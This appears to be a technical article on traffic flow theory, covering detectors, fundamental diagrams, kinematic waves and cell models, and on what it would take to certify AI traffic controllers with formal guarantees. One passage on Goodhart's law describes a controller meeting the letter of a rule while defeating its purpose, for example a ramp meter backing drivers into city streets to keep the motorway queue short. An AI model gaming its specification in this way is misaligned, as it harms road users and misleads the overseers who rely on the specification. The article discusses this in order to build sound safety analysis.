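# Traffic flow theory as a basis for certifying AI traffic control and routing

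## Traffic measurements, traffic control and model-based guarantees

Traffic flow theory is the branch of transport engineering that describes how vehicles behave together on a road. It relates the number of vehicles passing a point to how closely they follow one another and how fast they go. Engineers use it to predict where a queue will form, how far back it will reach and when it will clear. Its best-known equations date from the 1950s.

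For most of that time, people or fairly simple rules acted on the predictions. AI systems have started to take over some of this work. One sets the speed limits on a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. Some AI safety researchers want systems with this kind of power over the physical world to carry a mathematical guarantee. Any guarantee about traffic needs an assumption about how traffic responds to control, and traffic flow theory is the obvious source for that assumption. Whether the theory is accurate and stable enough depends partly on its mathematics and partly on the wire loops in the road that measure traffic.

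### Flow, density and speed

The headway between two successive vehicles in a lane is the time between their passing the same point, and their spacing is the distance between them at one instant. In *Traffic Flow Theory*, Knoop (2020) measures both from rear bumper to rear bumper, so each includes the length of one vehicle.

Flow and density describe the traffic stream by averaging over many vehicles. Flow, q, is the number of vehicles passing a point per hour, or 3,600 divided by the mean headway in seconds. Density, k, is the number of vehicles per kilometre of road, or 1,000 divided by the mean spacing in metres. A headway of 4 seconds means a flow of 900 vehicles an hour, and a spacing of 100 metres means a density of 10 vehicles per kilometre. A car that covers 100 metres in 4 seconds is travelling at 90 km/h, and the flow equals the density times this speed (10 × 90 = 900).

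The basic identity of traffic flow theory is that flow equals density times mean speed, or q = ku. *Traffic flow theory and modelling* (Knoop and Hoogendoorn, 2023) derives it from a road of length X on which every vehicle travels at speed u. The road holds kX vehicles, and all of them pass the far end within a time T = X/u. An observer there counts qT vehicles in that time, so kX = qT and therefore q = ku.

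When vehicles travel at different speeds, the identity holds only for the average speed over the road, which engineers call the space-mean speed. If each kilometre of road holds five cars doing 60 km/h and five doing 120, the space-mean speed is 90 km/h and the flow is 900 vehicles an hour, as before. But in that hour 300 slow cars and 600 fast ones pass any given point, so the average speed recorded there, called the time-mean speed, is 100 km/h. Dividing the flow by 100 gives a density of 9 vehicles per kilometre, when the true density is 10. Knoop and Hoogendoorn report differences between the two averages as high as 100% on the A9 motorway near Amsterdam. The Dutch motorway monitoring system collects the time-mean speed, which is less useful for most purposes.

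### What the detectors measure

Density is hard to measure directly, because doing so takes something like an aerial photograph of the whole road. Most traffic data come from inductive loops, which are coils of wire in the pavement. A metal body above the coil lowers its inductance, and a roadside unit converts the change into a signal that a vehicle is there. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006), a single loop directly detects only the passage and presence of vehicles. Algorithms have to infer speed and density from the signal.

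The usual stand-in for density is occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle covers the detector. A vehicle covers the loop while it travels its own length plus the loop's length, and the next vehicle arrives one spacing later. At a steady speed, then,

$$o = \frac{L_{\text{vehicle}} + L_{\text{loop}}}{s}$$

where s is the spacing. Cars 4.2 metres long, 100 metres apart, give an occupancy of 6% over a 1.8-metre loop. So do lorries 16.2 metres long and 300 metres apart, although the density is then only a third as high. The conversion from occupancy to density therefore depends on an assumed vehicle length. A pair of loops about a metre apart removes the need to assume: the delay between the two signals gives the speed, and the speed together with the time spent over one loop gives the length.

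Other sensors have their own limitations. Microwave radar measures speed directly, but the continuous-wave Doppler type cannot detect vehicles that have stopped, such as those in a queue. A camera covers several lanes at once, but if it is mounted at the roadside, a tall lorry can hide the cars behind it or overlap the next lane in the image and cause a false count. Phones in moving cars give positions and speeds along whole routes, but only for some of the vehicles, so the total number on the road has to be estimated.

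Loop counts can also be inaccurate. The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025) reports average errors from 4.0% to 45.5%, depending mostly on installation and maintenance. Some of that error is systematic. In stop-and-go traffic, loops can count two vehicles close together as one, so counts are often accurate off-peak but too low at the peak. A controller that relies on loops may therefore have its least accurate data when traffic is heaviest.

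### Modelling the stream or the driver

Macroscopic models treat traffic as a fluid and describe it by its flow, density and mean speed at each place and time, without representing individual vehicles. They assume that vehicles are conserved (a vehicle that enters a stretch of road and has not left must still be there), and they usually include a curve, called the fundamental diagram, that gives the flow at each density. Microscopic models follow every vehicle, with a rule for how each driver responds to the vehicle in front.

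A description of aggregate traffic can be more dependable than a more detailed description of individual cars. Drivers differ from each other and change their behaviour from one minute to the next, so nobody can say when a particular car will brake. Averages vary much less. If headways were independent, with a standard deviation half their mean, a single headway would typically differ from the mean by 50%, but the average of 900 headways would typically differ from it by less than 2%. Vehicles are also conserved, whatever their drivers intend, and there are limits to how closely people will follow. Knoop and Hoogendoorn give a typical minimum headway of around 1.5 seconds in dry conditions, which is equivalent to about 2,400 vehicles an hour in one lane.

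The assumption that errors are independent is weak because one driver's braking makes the next driver brake, and rain can lengthen everyone's headway at once. Such correlated errors do not average out. Knoop and Hoogendoorn therefore treat capacity, the highest flow a stretch of road can sustain, as a random quantity rather than a constant.

### What a controller can change

An AI traffic system can control traffic in four main ways. It can change the posted speed limit with conditions, for example to slow drivers before they reach the tail of a queue. It can run ramp meters, which are traffic lights on the slip roads that let vehicles onto the motorway at a chosen rate, though this creates a queue on the ramp. It can time the signals in a city, which determines which approaches to a junction discharge and for how long. It can also advise drivers on routes, through roadside signs or an app,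 which shifts demand from one road to another.

Traffic signals, speed limits and route advice differ in how much they leave to the driver. Most people stop at a red light, but far fewer drive at exactly the posted limit, and a driver can ignore route advice entirely. A model used to certify a speed-limit or routing system therefore has to include driver compliance as well as the road.

### World model, specification and verifier

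In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system. A million miles of safe test driving supports a claim about future driving only if conditions stay the same. Their alternative combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of what must, or must never, happen. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails.

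In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. Using a set of distributions instead of just one allows for uncertainty that can't be given precise probabilities. For a road network, the state might be the number of vehicles on each road, the action might be a choice of green lights, and the observation might be the detector readings. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a controller with a world model, such as the probability that no queue grows too long. The verifier computes or estimates that number.

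The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, which may be the hardest requirement to meet for traffic. If feasible, the model should over-approximate those effects, meaning that it allows for more than will really happen. Suppose arrivals at a junction usually run between 800 and 1,000 vehicles an hour. If the model allows for anything from 600 to 1,200, the verifier has to check the controller against that whole range, and a bad forecast doesn't undermine the guarantee as long as actual arrivals stay within it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way, with a model that lists what people might do without predicting which they will do, and a proof that works for every possibility listed. However, a range can be too wide to prove anything. For example, if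 the model allows any road to close at any moment, no signal plan can keep queues short in every case the model allows.

Critics can object that the world is too complicated for any such model to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they calculate, a guarantee proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For traffic, with one-minute steps and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 89% for a two-hour peak and 24% for a full day. The paper also recommends monitoring the assumptions while the system runs, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over, which for traffic signals could be a fixed timing plan.

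None of the paper's eight worked examples is a traffic controller (the closest is a self-driving car), and the wider agenda is still at an early stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and calls them challenging to construct. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British government-funded research programme, says the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA (2025), the agency behind the programme, has since shifted its effort from specialised AI systems towards the mathematical tools themselves, because general AI models had improved faster than it expected.

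### Three traffic specifications

A specification for traffic can be short. Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, write theirs in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "next", and construct signal controllers that provably satisfy them as long as arrivals stay within stated bounds. In ordinary words, three useful examples would be:

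- No queue ever reaches the junction upstream of it.
- Every queue that forms eventually clears.
- After an evacuation order, the area is empty of vehicles before a stated deadline.

The rule about upstream junctions only makes sense in a model where queues take up road. Knoop describes a simpler model, the vertical queue, which stacks the waiting vehicles on top of one another at the bottleneck. It is fine for computing delays but can't be used for this rule, because its queues have no length. The phrase "eventually clears" sets no time limit, so a queue that lasts until three in the morning satisfies it. The evacuation rule depends on how many vehicles can leave over several hours, so the effect of a modest error in capacity adds up. If the roads carry 10% less than the model assumes, a ten-hour clearance takes more than eleven hours.

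A controller can also satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a rule covers only the motorway, a ramp meter can keep the motorway queue short by holding drivers on the ramp until they block a city street.

### Four tests for a traffic model

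Before a guarantee can rest on a traffic model, the model has to pass four tests:

1. Does it fit the data?
2. Does it come with a bound on its own error?
3. Does it hold in rare conditions?
4. Does it still hold once a controller acts on it?

A model's fit to data is the easiest thing to check. Engineers calibrate the model by choosing parameters that match one set of data, then validate it on data they held back. But a good average fit doesn't limit how large any single error can be. If a model predicts a queue of 40 vehicles and its average error is 5, some queues will exceed 45. A proof that queues never block a junction with room for 45 must therefore account for how often this happens, or use a limit that queues never exceed.

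Rare conditions are a problem because the data come mostly from ordinary days. A year of commuting data used to calibrate a model may include a handful of serious crashes and no evacuation, yet a wrong speed limit or diversion could do the most damage during such events. The model's errors in those conditions would barely change its average error over the year.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of world models that AI systems learn from data, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, in part because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The same applies to models whose equations people wrote by hand. If a controller compares fifty signal plans using a model that is right on average but slightly wrong about each, it will choose the plan with the best predicted result, which is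 more likely than the others to be one the model overrated. Drivers also adapt to the control itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. Commuters could similarly learn to discount a speed limit that changes every few minutes, and no amount of data from before the controller was switched on would show this.

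## The fundamental diagram: flow as a function of density

The identity q = ku contains three quantities, so knowing one of them is not enough to find the other two without a second relation. The fundamental diagram provides that relation by giving the flow at each density, and the identity then gives the speed. According to TU Delft's *Fundamental diagrams*, such a curve can be expected because drivers on average behave the same way under the same average conditions. At a given speed they leave roughly the same distance to the vehicle ahead, and that distance determines the density.

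Flow is certain to be zero at both ends of the curve, where the road is either empty or so full that nobody can move. The density at that standstill is the jam density, kj. Flow peaks somewhere in between, at the capacity, and the density at the peak is the critical density. Any flow below capacity therefore occurs at two densities. A count of 1,000 vehicles an hour could come from a half-empty lane or a crawling queue, so a controller needs occupancy or speed as well as counts.

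The curve varies with the width and gradient of the road, the share of lorries, the drivers' familiarity with the route, the light and the weather. TU Delft puts capacity in rain on dense asphalt at 91% of its ideal value, and at 88% if it is also dark and the road is unlit. A lane that can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour on a dry day would lose 180 of them in daytime rain and 240 in rain on an unlit road at night.

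### Greenshields' parabola

The American engineer Bruce Greenshields published the best-known early version in 1935. He assumed that mean speed falls in a straight line, from the free speed v on an empty road to zero at the jam density:

$$u = v\left(1 - \frac{k}{k_j}\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by k turns the line into a parabola for flow:

$$q = vk\left(1 - \frac{k}{k_j}\right)$$

The slope of the flow-density curve, v(1 − 2k/kj), is zero at k = kj/2. The critical density is therefore half the jam density, the speed there is half the free speed, and the capacity is v·kj/4. On Greenshields' own line, speed starts at 43.8 mph and falls by 0.221 mph for each extra vehicle per mile. This gives a free speed of 70 km/h, a jam density of 123 vehicles per kilometre and a capacity of about 2,170 vehicles an hour.

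Greenshields fitted his linear speed-density model to seven observations from a road with one lane in each direction. Six lay close together near the free speed and only one came from congested traffic, so the line joins a cluster to a single point. Fred Hall, in a review chapter excerpted in the University of Idaho's *Speed-Flow-Density Relationships*, finds the simple method unsurprising for 1935, but is surprised that engineers accepted the result for so long. The model dominated the field for more than 50 years. In a further excerpt, *Greenshields' Model*, Hall adds that the data came from holiday traffic on a road that was not a freeway, and that Greenshields averaged overlapping groups of vehicles before fitting the curve.

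The shape is wrong for motorways, and the error matters to a controller. Motorway speeds barely fall until the road is fairly full, and TU Delft suggests a critical density of about a fifth of the jam density rather than half.

### The triangular diagram

An alternative, which TU Delft credits to the traffic theorist Carlos Daganzo, replaces the parabola with two straight lines:

$$q = \min\{\,vk,\; w(k_j - k)\,\}$$

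The first term describes free traffic, in which everyone drives at the free speed and flow rises in proportion to density. The second describes congestion, in which each extra vehicle per kilometre reduces the flow by w, until it reaches zero at the jam density. (The constant w is also the speed at which disturbances travel back through a queue.)

If v = 100 km/h, w = 20 km/h and kj = 120 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, the lines cross where 100k = 20(120 − k), which gives a critical density of 20 and a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour. A flow of 1,000 occurs both at a density of 10, where cars travel at 100 km/h, and at a density of 70, where they travel at about 14 km/h.

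A parabola with the same free speed and jam density peaks at 3,000 vehicles an hour, at a density of 60 vehicles per kilometre. The triangle gives a flow of only 1,200 vehicles an hour and a speed of 20 km/h at that density. If the triangle is right, a ramp meter set to the parabola's optimum density will hold the motorway in a traffic jam.

The straight congested branch follows from a simple rule of driving. Suppose that each driver leaves a standstill spacing of 1/kj plus the distance covered in a fixed time T, so that the spacing is 1/kj + Tu. Density is the inverse of spacing, and solving for the flow gives

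$$q = ku = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k_j}\right)$$

This is the second term of the triangle, with w = 1/(T·kj). In the example, the standstill spacing is 8.3 metres and T is 1.5 seconds. Hall gives the same interpretation, in which drivers keep a roughly constant time gap until they reach the speed they want and then stop responding to the spacing.

Because the parameters have physical meanings, a verifier can work with ranges for them. For example, if T ranges from 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, the capacity ranges from 2,000 down to about 1,710 vehicles an hour.

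Greenshields found this rule a year before he published his parabola. He filmed 794 vehicles in moving queues and fitted a straight line to their spacing, which came to 21 feet plus 1.1 feet for each mile per hour of speed (Coifman, 2024, *Microscopic Discontinuities Disrupting Hydrodynamic and Continuum Traffic Flow Models*). This line corresponds to a standstill spacing of 6.4 metres and a time gap of 0.75 seconds, and it gives the congested branch of a triangular fundamental diagram.

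### How well the curves fit

Researchers have proposed many other shapes. Lei, Gong and Yang (2024) note in *Unraveling stochastic fundamental diagrams considering empirical knowledge* that none of the early single-equation models fits the data reasonably well over the whole range of densities. Modellers therefore joined separate equations for free and congested traffic.

The largest comparison is by Bramich, Menéndez and Ambühl. In *Fitting Empirical Fundamental Diagrams of Road Traffic*, they fitted 50 published models to 10,150 diagrams from detectors in 25 cities. They ranked the models with information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The Akaike criterion, for example, is

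$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2N$$

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and N is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The clear winner, on every type of road and at every level of congestion, was the Sun model, a flexible curve with no prescribed shape.

This result is of limited use to a certifier. A flexible curve fits well because it follows the recorded data, but its form does not constrain it at densities the detector seldom or never recorded. Many of the records are also short. According to a 2021 abstract by Bramich and colleagues, 13 of the 25 cities contributed two weeks of measurements or less.

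Among curves with a fixed shape, the triangle fits motorway data well. *Empirical analysis of the variability in the flow-density relationship for smart motorways* (2019) compared several forms on 64 stretches of road. The triangle and a version of it with a rounded peak had consistently lower errors than the others and were almost indistinguishable from each other.

Coifman offers an explanation for why some data trace a triangle and others a smooth curve. He used records of individual vehicles from paired loop detectors at five sites, four in California and one in Columbus, Ohio, on 273 days over 18 years. He grouped the vehicles into 30-second samples, kept only those of ordinary car length, and counted each vehicle's whole headway in a single sample. He then sorted the samples by how much their headways varied, and within each group found the median flow and density at each speed.

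Samples with nearly uniform headways (a standard deviation below 0.6 seconds) traced a triangle. As the headways became less even, the curve became rounder and fell inside the triangle. The pattern held at all five sites, except in one lane just upstream of a lane drop, where even the uneven samples traced a triangle.

Long gaps account for the difference. In the worked example, cars following one another at 50 km/h have headways of 2.1 seconds, a flow of 1,714 vehicles an hour. If one driver in ten leaves 6 seconds instead, the average flow falls to about 1,450 and the density to 29, where the triangle gives a flow of 1,820. Nine of the ten drivers still follow the triangle's rule exactly, but the average lies well below the triangle. Coifman found that the longest headway in a sample was almost proportional to the standard deviation, and typically reached 4.6 seconds in samples at the edge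 of his most uneven group.

The triangle may therefore correctly describe steady car-following and still overstate the flow in a lane. A proof that a queue will clear in time needs a lower limit on flow, and the triangle is closer to an upper limit. Coifman also points out that the driver behind a long gap can choose to keep or close it, and that no deterministic model can predict the choice. Because the gaps come and go, traffic can shift between the triangle and the rounder curves from one half-minute to the next.

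### Why congested data scatter

At low densities, flow is almost a perfect function of density. At higher densities, the measured points spread into a wide cloud, which *A comparison of data-fitted first order traffic models and their second order generalizations* (2012) describes as typical of highways worldwide. The spread is therefore largest in dense traffic, which is the traffic that controllers are meant to manage.

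Some of the scatter comes from averaging over an interval in which traffic conditions change. Suppose the tail of a queue passes a detector halfway through a five-minute interval, with a density of 18 and a flow of 1,800 before it, and a density of 45 and a flow of 1,500 after it. Both states lie on the example triangle, but their average, a density of 31.5 and a flow of 1,650, lies below it, since the triangle gives a flow of 1,770 at that density. The fundamental diagram properly describes only stationary traffic, meaning traffic whose conditions stay the same throughout a measurement. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (Anupriya, Graham and colleagues, 2021) reviews work by Cassidy, who showed in 1998 that points from sustained, nearly stationary periods fall on well-defined curves.

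Shorter intervals avoid some of this blurring but create a rounding problem. One vehicle more or less changes the calculated flow by 120 vehicles per hour in a 30-second count, but by only 4 in a 15-minute count. Coifman gives 20 seconds to 15 minutes as the usual range of sampling periods, so detectors at the short end record scatter caused by rounding rather than by driver behavior.

Other causes of scatter would remain even with perfect measurement. Lorries take up more road than cars and respond differently. Drivers keep different following distances, and rain can affect all of them for a whole afternoon. A certifier has to separate these causes from measurement artefacts, because a lane with noisy counts can still clear its queue on schedule, but a lane full of lorries in the rain may not.

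### Stochastic diagrams

A stochastic fundamental diagram replaces the single flow at each density with a probability distribution. In *FitFun* (2023), Bramich and colleagues write it as

$$Q \sim D\big(\mu(k),\, \sigma(k),\, \nu(k),\, \tau(k)\big)$$

where Q is the flow that a detector measures, D is a family of distributions, μ sets its location, σ its spread, and ν and τ its shape. All four can change with density. Ordinary least squares, the method behind most published curves, amounts to assuming a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere. Their data rule that assumption out completely. The measured flows are skewed, and both the skew and the spread depend on density.

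The choice of noise model matters. For a detector in London, Bramich and colleagues kept the formula for the curve but allowed the spread and skew to vary. The new version was more than 10⁵² times as likely as the old one according to the information criteria. The constant-spread fits also seemed to estimate capacity less reliably. Lei and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, which estimates both the average and the uncertainty from the data without a formula for the curve.

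This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues ask of a world model, since it gives the probability of a bad outcome along with the prediction. However, *FitFun* treats successive measurements as independent, and a queue's length depends on many intervals in a row. Suppose one five-minute interval in ten has a flow at least 10% below the curve. If the intervals were independent, the chance that all twelve in an hour were that low would be one in a trillion. If the low flows come from steady rain, the chance could be several per cent, so a model that assumes independence can fit every interval's distribution correctly and still greatly underestimate the chance of a low-flow hour.

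### Using the curve to predict an intervention

All of these fits describe traffic that researchers observed without changing it, but traffic control requires predicting the effect of a change. Suppose a lane has a density of 70 and a flow of 1,000 because a crash downstream lets only 1,000 vehicles an hour past. A ramp meter can clear the queue by thinning out the traffic, but the lane will then carry 1,000 vehicles an hour at a density of 10. The meter can't double the flow by lowering the density to 20, even though the example triangle pairs that density with a flow of 2,000, because the crash still limits the flow. The triangle describes the traffic correctly before and after metering, but using it to predict what metering can achieve gives the wrong answer.

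Weather causes a related problem, confounding, because rain can reduce flow and raise occupancy at the same time. If an engineer pools wet and dry days, the wet days contribute a disproportionate share of the high-occupancy points, and the fitted curve falls more steeply than it would in constant weather. In dense traffic, density also depends on speed as much as the reverse because, as TU Delft notes, drivers adopt the speed of the vehicle in front and control only their distance from it.

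Anupriya and colleagues tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, a method economists use when they cannot run an experiment. The instrument must shift occupancy but have no connection with the hidden causes of flow, and the method uses only the variation in occupancy that the instrument produces. Their instrument, z, is the average occupancy in the half-hour around the same time on the previous workday. Demand follows a daily rhythm, so occupancy on the previous workday predicts today's, but it cannot directly affect how many vehicles pass today.

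The method estimates two equations together:

$$o = h(z) + \varepsilon_1, \qquad q = S(o) + \varepsilon_2$$

Here o is today's occupancy, q is the flow, and S is the causal curve. The term ε₁ is the part of today's occupancy that yesterday's does not predict. If a storm unexpectedly raises occupancy, the increase appears in ε₁. The method estimates how such increases are related to flow and removes their effect from S. Both h and S are flexible curves, so the data determine their shapes. In a simulation with 10,000 observations and a known curve, the method recovered that curve, while the same kind of flexible fit without the instrument was badly biased.

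Anupriya and colleagues applied this correction to five-minute detector data from three Californian bottlenecks: the approach to the Caldecott Tunnel on State Route 24, a merge on State Route 91 and a lane drop on State Route 12. The correction made a notable difference only in congestion. Without the instrument, flow fell significantly as occupancy rose at all three sites, which is the backward-bending branch of the textbook diagram. With the instrument, that branch disappeared on Routes 24 and 91, where flow showed no significant further change once the bottleneck was active, and the estimated capacity drop shrank or disappeared too. The branch remained only on Route 12, which joins a busy interstate just downstream.

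They attribute the backward bend to obstructions further down the road, as in the crash example. Routes 24 and 91 had no such obstruction near the study sites. If this explanation is right, a congested branch fitted at one place partly describes conditions elsewhere, and a controller can't count on being able to move the traffic state along it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the instrument is weakest in congestion. Anupriya and colleagues measured the instrument's strength with an F-statistic and took 10 as the minimum. On Route 91, the F-statistic was about 34,500 where the previous day's occupancy was 15% or less, and 57 where occupancy was higher. The lower value is still above the minimum, but the curve is based on much less information beyond the peak than before it. A finding of no significant change there could mean that flow is constant, or that the data are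 too limited to show a fall.

The instrument, yesterday's occupancy, may also share hidden causes with today's flow. A wet spell or roadworks can last for two days and affect both. The daily rhythm that makes yesterday's occupancy a good predictor also brings back the same lorries, commuters and low sun at the same hour. If these change how people drive, they bias the estimate through the instrument, and testing the instrument's strength would not detect the bias.

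The corrected capacity estimate for the tunnel, where four lanes narrow to two, is hard to believe. It is 6,141 vehicles an hour, compared with 4,100 in earlier engineering work. Anupriya and colleagues say the older figure is lower because it was based on only a few days of data. But 6,141 vehicles an hour in two lanes would mean an average headway of less than 1.2 seconds in each lane. It seems more likely that the detector covered more lanes than the bottleneck has.

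### Diagrams for whole districts

A city-centre traffic controller may not need a separate flow-density curve for every street. In 2008 Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo reported, using data from detectors and taxis in Yokohama, that average flow across a district follows average density fairly closely even when the data for individual streets scatter widely. Engineers use such network-wide diagrams to decide how many vehicles to let into a district before its streets clog.

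*Estimating the urban traffic state with limited traffic data using the MFD* (2020) reports that a commonly fitted cubic curve often turns upwards again before it reaches the jam density. A controller that optimised over such a curve could wrongly calculate that adding cars to a nearly gridlocked district would improve its flow.

Network-wide diagrams also show hysteresis, meaning that flow depends on how the traffic reached its density. A district often carries less traffic while congestion is clearing than it did at the same average density while congestion was building, because queues linger on some streets after others have emptied. A verifier would have to either allow for both flows at a given average density or also track how vehicles are spread across the streets.

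## Kinematic waves: how queues grow, spread and clear

The kinematic wave model can predict when a queue will reach a junction by combining the fundamental diagram with the conservation of vehicles. The diagram alone cannot do this because it does not include time. Lighthill and Whitham's *On kinematic waves* (1955) borrowed the approach from theories of river floods and of air flow around supersonic projectiles. Richards published the same model independently a year later, so engineers also call it the LWR model.

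### From counting vehicles to waves

Take a short stretch of road with no ramps. Over any period, the number of vehicles on it changes by the number that enter minus the number that leave. In the limit of a very short stretch and a very short period, this becomes

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = 0$$

where x is the position along the road and t is time. The equation holds whatever drivers do, but it has two unknowns. The model removes one by assuming that the flow at each place and moment depends only on the density there, so that q = Q(k), where Q is the fundamental diagram. Then

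$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial t} + Q'(k)\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial x} = 0$$

An observer who moves along the road at the characteristic speed c = Q′(k), the slope of the fundamental diagram at density k, sees the density stay constant. Since q = ku, c also equals u + k(du/dk). The mean speed u never rises with density, so c never exceeds u, and drivers in this model therefore react only to what is ahead of them.

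The triangular diagram has just two slopes. With the values used earlier, changes in free traffic move forward with the cars at 100 km/h, and changes inside a queue move backward at 20 km/h, however dense the queue is.

Where fast traffic runs into slow traffic, the density jumps. Lighthill and Whitham called such a jump a shock wave, and conservation determines its speed. If the jump moves at speed s, vehicles reach it from upstream at the rate q₁ − k₁s and leave it downstream at the rate q₂ − k₂s. No vehicles accumulate at the jump itself, so the two rates are equal and

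$$s = \frac{q_2 - q_1}{k_2 - k_1}$$

The shock speed is the change in flow divided by the change in density. If it is negative, the jump moves upstream.

The shape of the diagram affects how abruptly drivers change speed. With a smooth curve such as Greenshields' parabola, drivers slow down abruptly at a shock but speed up gradually through a spreading fan of waves. With the triangle, both changes are abrupt. Mohammadian, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Continuum Modelling of Freeway Traffic Flows*, point out that the smooth curve's fan can be far too long, because drivers leaving a jam for an empty road often get up to speed within a few hundred metres.

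Some curves flatten out again at high densities and sometimes fit detector data better. With these curves, however, simulated drivers in the wave model brake sharply at the tail of a queue and then keep slowing over a long distance, which real drivers don't do. Mohammadian and colleagues also cite a proof that the model has a unique solution if the diagram never curves upwards. A certifier therefore can't choose a curve for the wave equation by fit alone.

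### A crash on a three-lane motorway

Suppose that three lanes each follow the example triangle, so the road has a capacity of 6,000 vehicles an hour and a jam density of 360 vehicles per kilometre. Demand is 4,500 vehicles an hour. A crash then limits the flow past one point to 3,000 vehicles an hour for 30 minutes. The triangle gives the density and speed of each kind of traffic upstream of the crash:

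| Traffic | Flow (vehicles/h) | Density (vehicles/km) | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the queue | 4,500 | 45 | 100 |
| In the queue | 3,000 | 210 | 14 |
| Released after clearance | 6,000 | 60 | 100 |

The density in the queue comes from the congested branch, since 3,000 = 20(360 − k) gives k = 210. The tail of the queue is a shock between the approaching traffic and the queued traffic, and its speed is

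$$s = \frac{3{,}000 - 4{,}500}{210 - 45} \approx -9.1 \text{ km/h}$$

After 30 minutes the tail is about 4.5 km upstream. The crew then clears the crash, and the cars at the front drive off at capacity. A second wave, between the queued and the released traffic, starts at the crash site and moves at (6,000 − 3,000)/(60 − 210) = −20 km/h, or 20 km/h upstream. Drivers keep joining the queue at the tail until this wave reaches it. The wave gains on the tail at 10.9 km/h and catches it after 25 minutes, 8.3 km upstream of the crash site.

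The queue is then gone, but a band of dense, fast traffic remains. Its rear edge moves forward at (6,000 − 4,500)/(60 − 45) = 100 km/h and passes the crash site five minutes later, 30 minutes after the crash was cleared.

The total delay follows from the flows alone. The number of delayed vehicles grows by 1,500 an hour for half an hour, reaching 750, and then falls at the same rate for another half hour. Plotted against time, this number forms a triangle whose area is the total delay, ½ × 1 hour × 750 vehicles = 375 vehicle-hours. That is an average of five minutes for each of the 4,500 vehicles delayed, and the longest delay is ten minutes.

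The queue keeps growing after the crash is cleared, for almost as long as it grew before. This matters for the rule that no queue may reach the next junction upstream. If that junction is 6 km away, the queue is still 1.5 km short of it when the crash is cleared, but blocks it about ten minutes later. A monitor that checked only the queue's current length would raise the alarm too late.

The result is also sensitive to the outflow. If 10% fewer vehicles get past the crash, or 2,700 an hour, the queue reaches 10 km and the delay rises by 32% to 495 vehicle-hours. The calculation is also optimistic because a queue often discharges at less than the road's full capacity.

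### The cell transmission model

Real demand varies from minute to minute and real roads have ramps, so engineers usually solve the equations by computer. The cell transmission model, which Daganzo published in 1994, cuts the road into cells and time into steps. At each step, a cell's density changes by its inflow minus its outflow:

$$k_i(t+\Delta t) = k_i(t) + \frac{\Delta t}{\Delta x}\,\big(q_{i-1,\,i} - q_{i,\,i+1}\big)$$

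Here Δx is the length of a cell, Δt is the time step, and q with two subscripts is the flow from one cell into the next. That flow is the smaller of what the upstream cell can send and what the downstream cell can receive:

$$q_{i,\,i+1} = \min\{\,vk_i,\; C,\; w(k_j - k_{i+1})\,\}$$

C is the capacity. The first two terms give the upstream demand, and the last two give the downstream supply. A cell has to be at least as long as the distance a car covers in one time step at the free speed, or cars could skip a cell.

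The crash can be modelled with cells 500 metres long and steps of 18 seconds. The cell just behind the queue has a density of 45 vehicles per kilometre and can send 4,500 vehicles an hour. The next cell ahead, with a density of 210, can accept only 20 × (360 − 210) = 3,000, so the flow between them is 3,000. The cell behind the queue therefore gains 7.5 vehicles in each step, which raises its density by 15, from 45 to 60 and then to 75. Once its density exceeds 135, it can no longer accept all 4,500 vehicles an hour, and the cell behind it begins to fill too.

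The computed tail of the queue is therefore spread over more than one cell, although the exact solution has a sharp edge. A proof about the cells needs a margin for this spread before it can be applied to a particular point on the road.

Mohammadian and colleagues call the cell transmission model the most widely used model for networks with several junctions. Daganzo extended it to merges and diverges in 1995. The model's rules consist of straight-line functions and minimums, which suits automated proof methods. Network versions usually assume that vehicles leave a cell in the order they entered it, so a blocked exit also holds up drivers who are going straight on. Real traffic doesn't always keep to this order, because vehicles overtake.

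### Newell's method

Gordon Newell found a way in 1993 to avoid the cells altogether. His method uses the cumulative count N, the number of vehicles that have passed a point since some starting time. Suppose there are detectors upstream at U and downstream at D, and an engineer wants the count at a point M between them. With a triangular diagram, it is

$$N_M(t) = \min\left\{ N_U\!\left(t - \frac{L_U}{v}\right),\; N_D\!\left(t - \frac{L_D}{w}\right) + k_j L_D \right\}$$

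where L_U and L_D are the distances from M to the two detectors. The first term applies when traffic at M is free: whatever passed U arrives at M after the free travel time. The second applies when M is inside a queue. Conditions at D then travel back to M at speed w, and an observer moving with them meets oncoming vehicles at the rate q + wk. On the congested branch this always equals w·kj, whatever the density, so the observer meets kj·L_D vehicles on the way.

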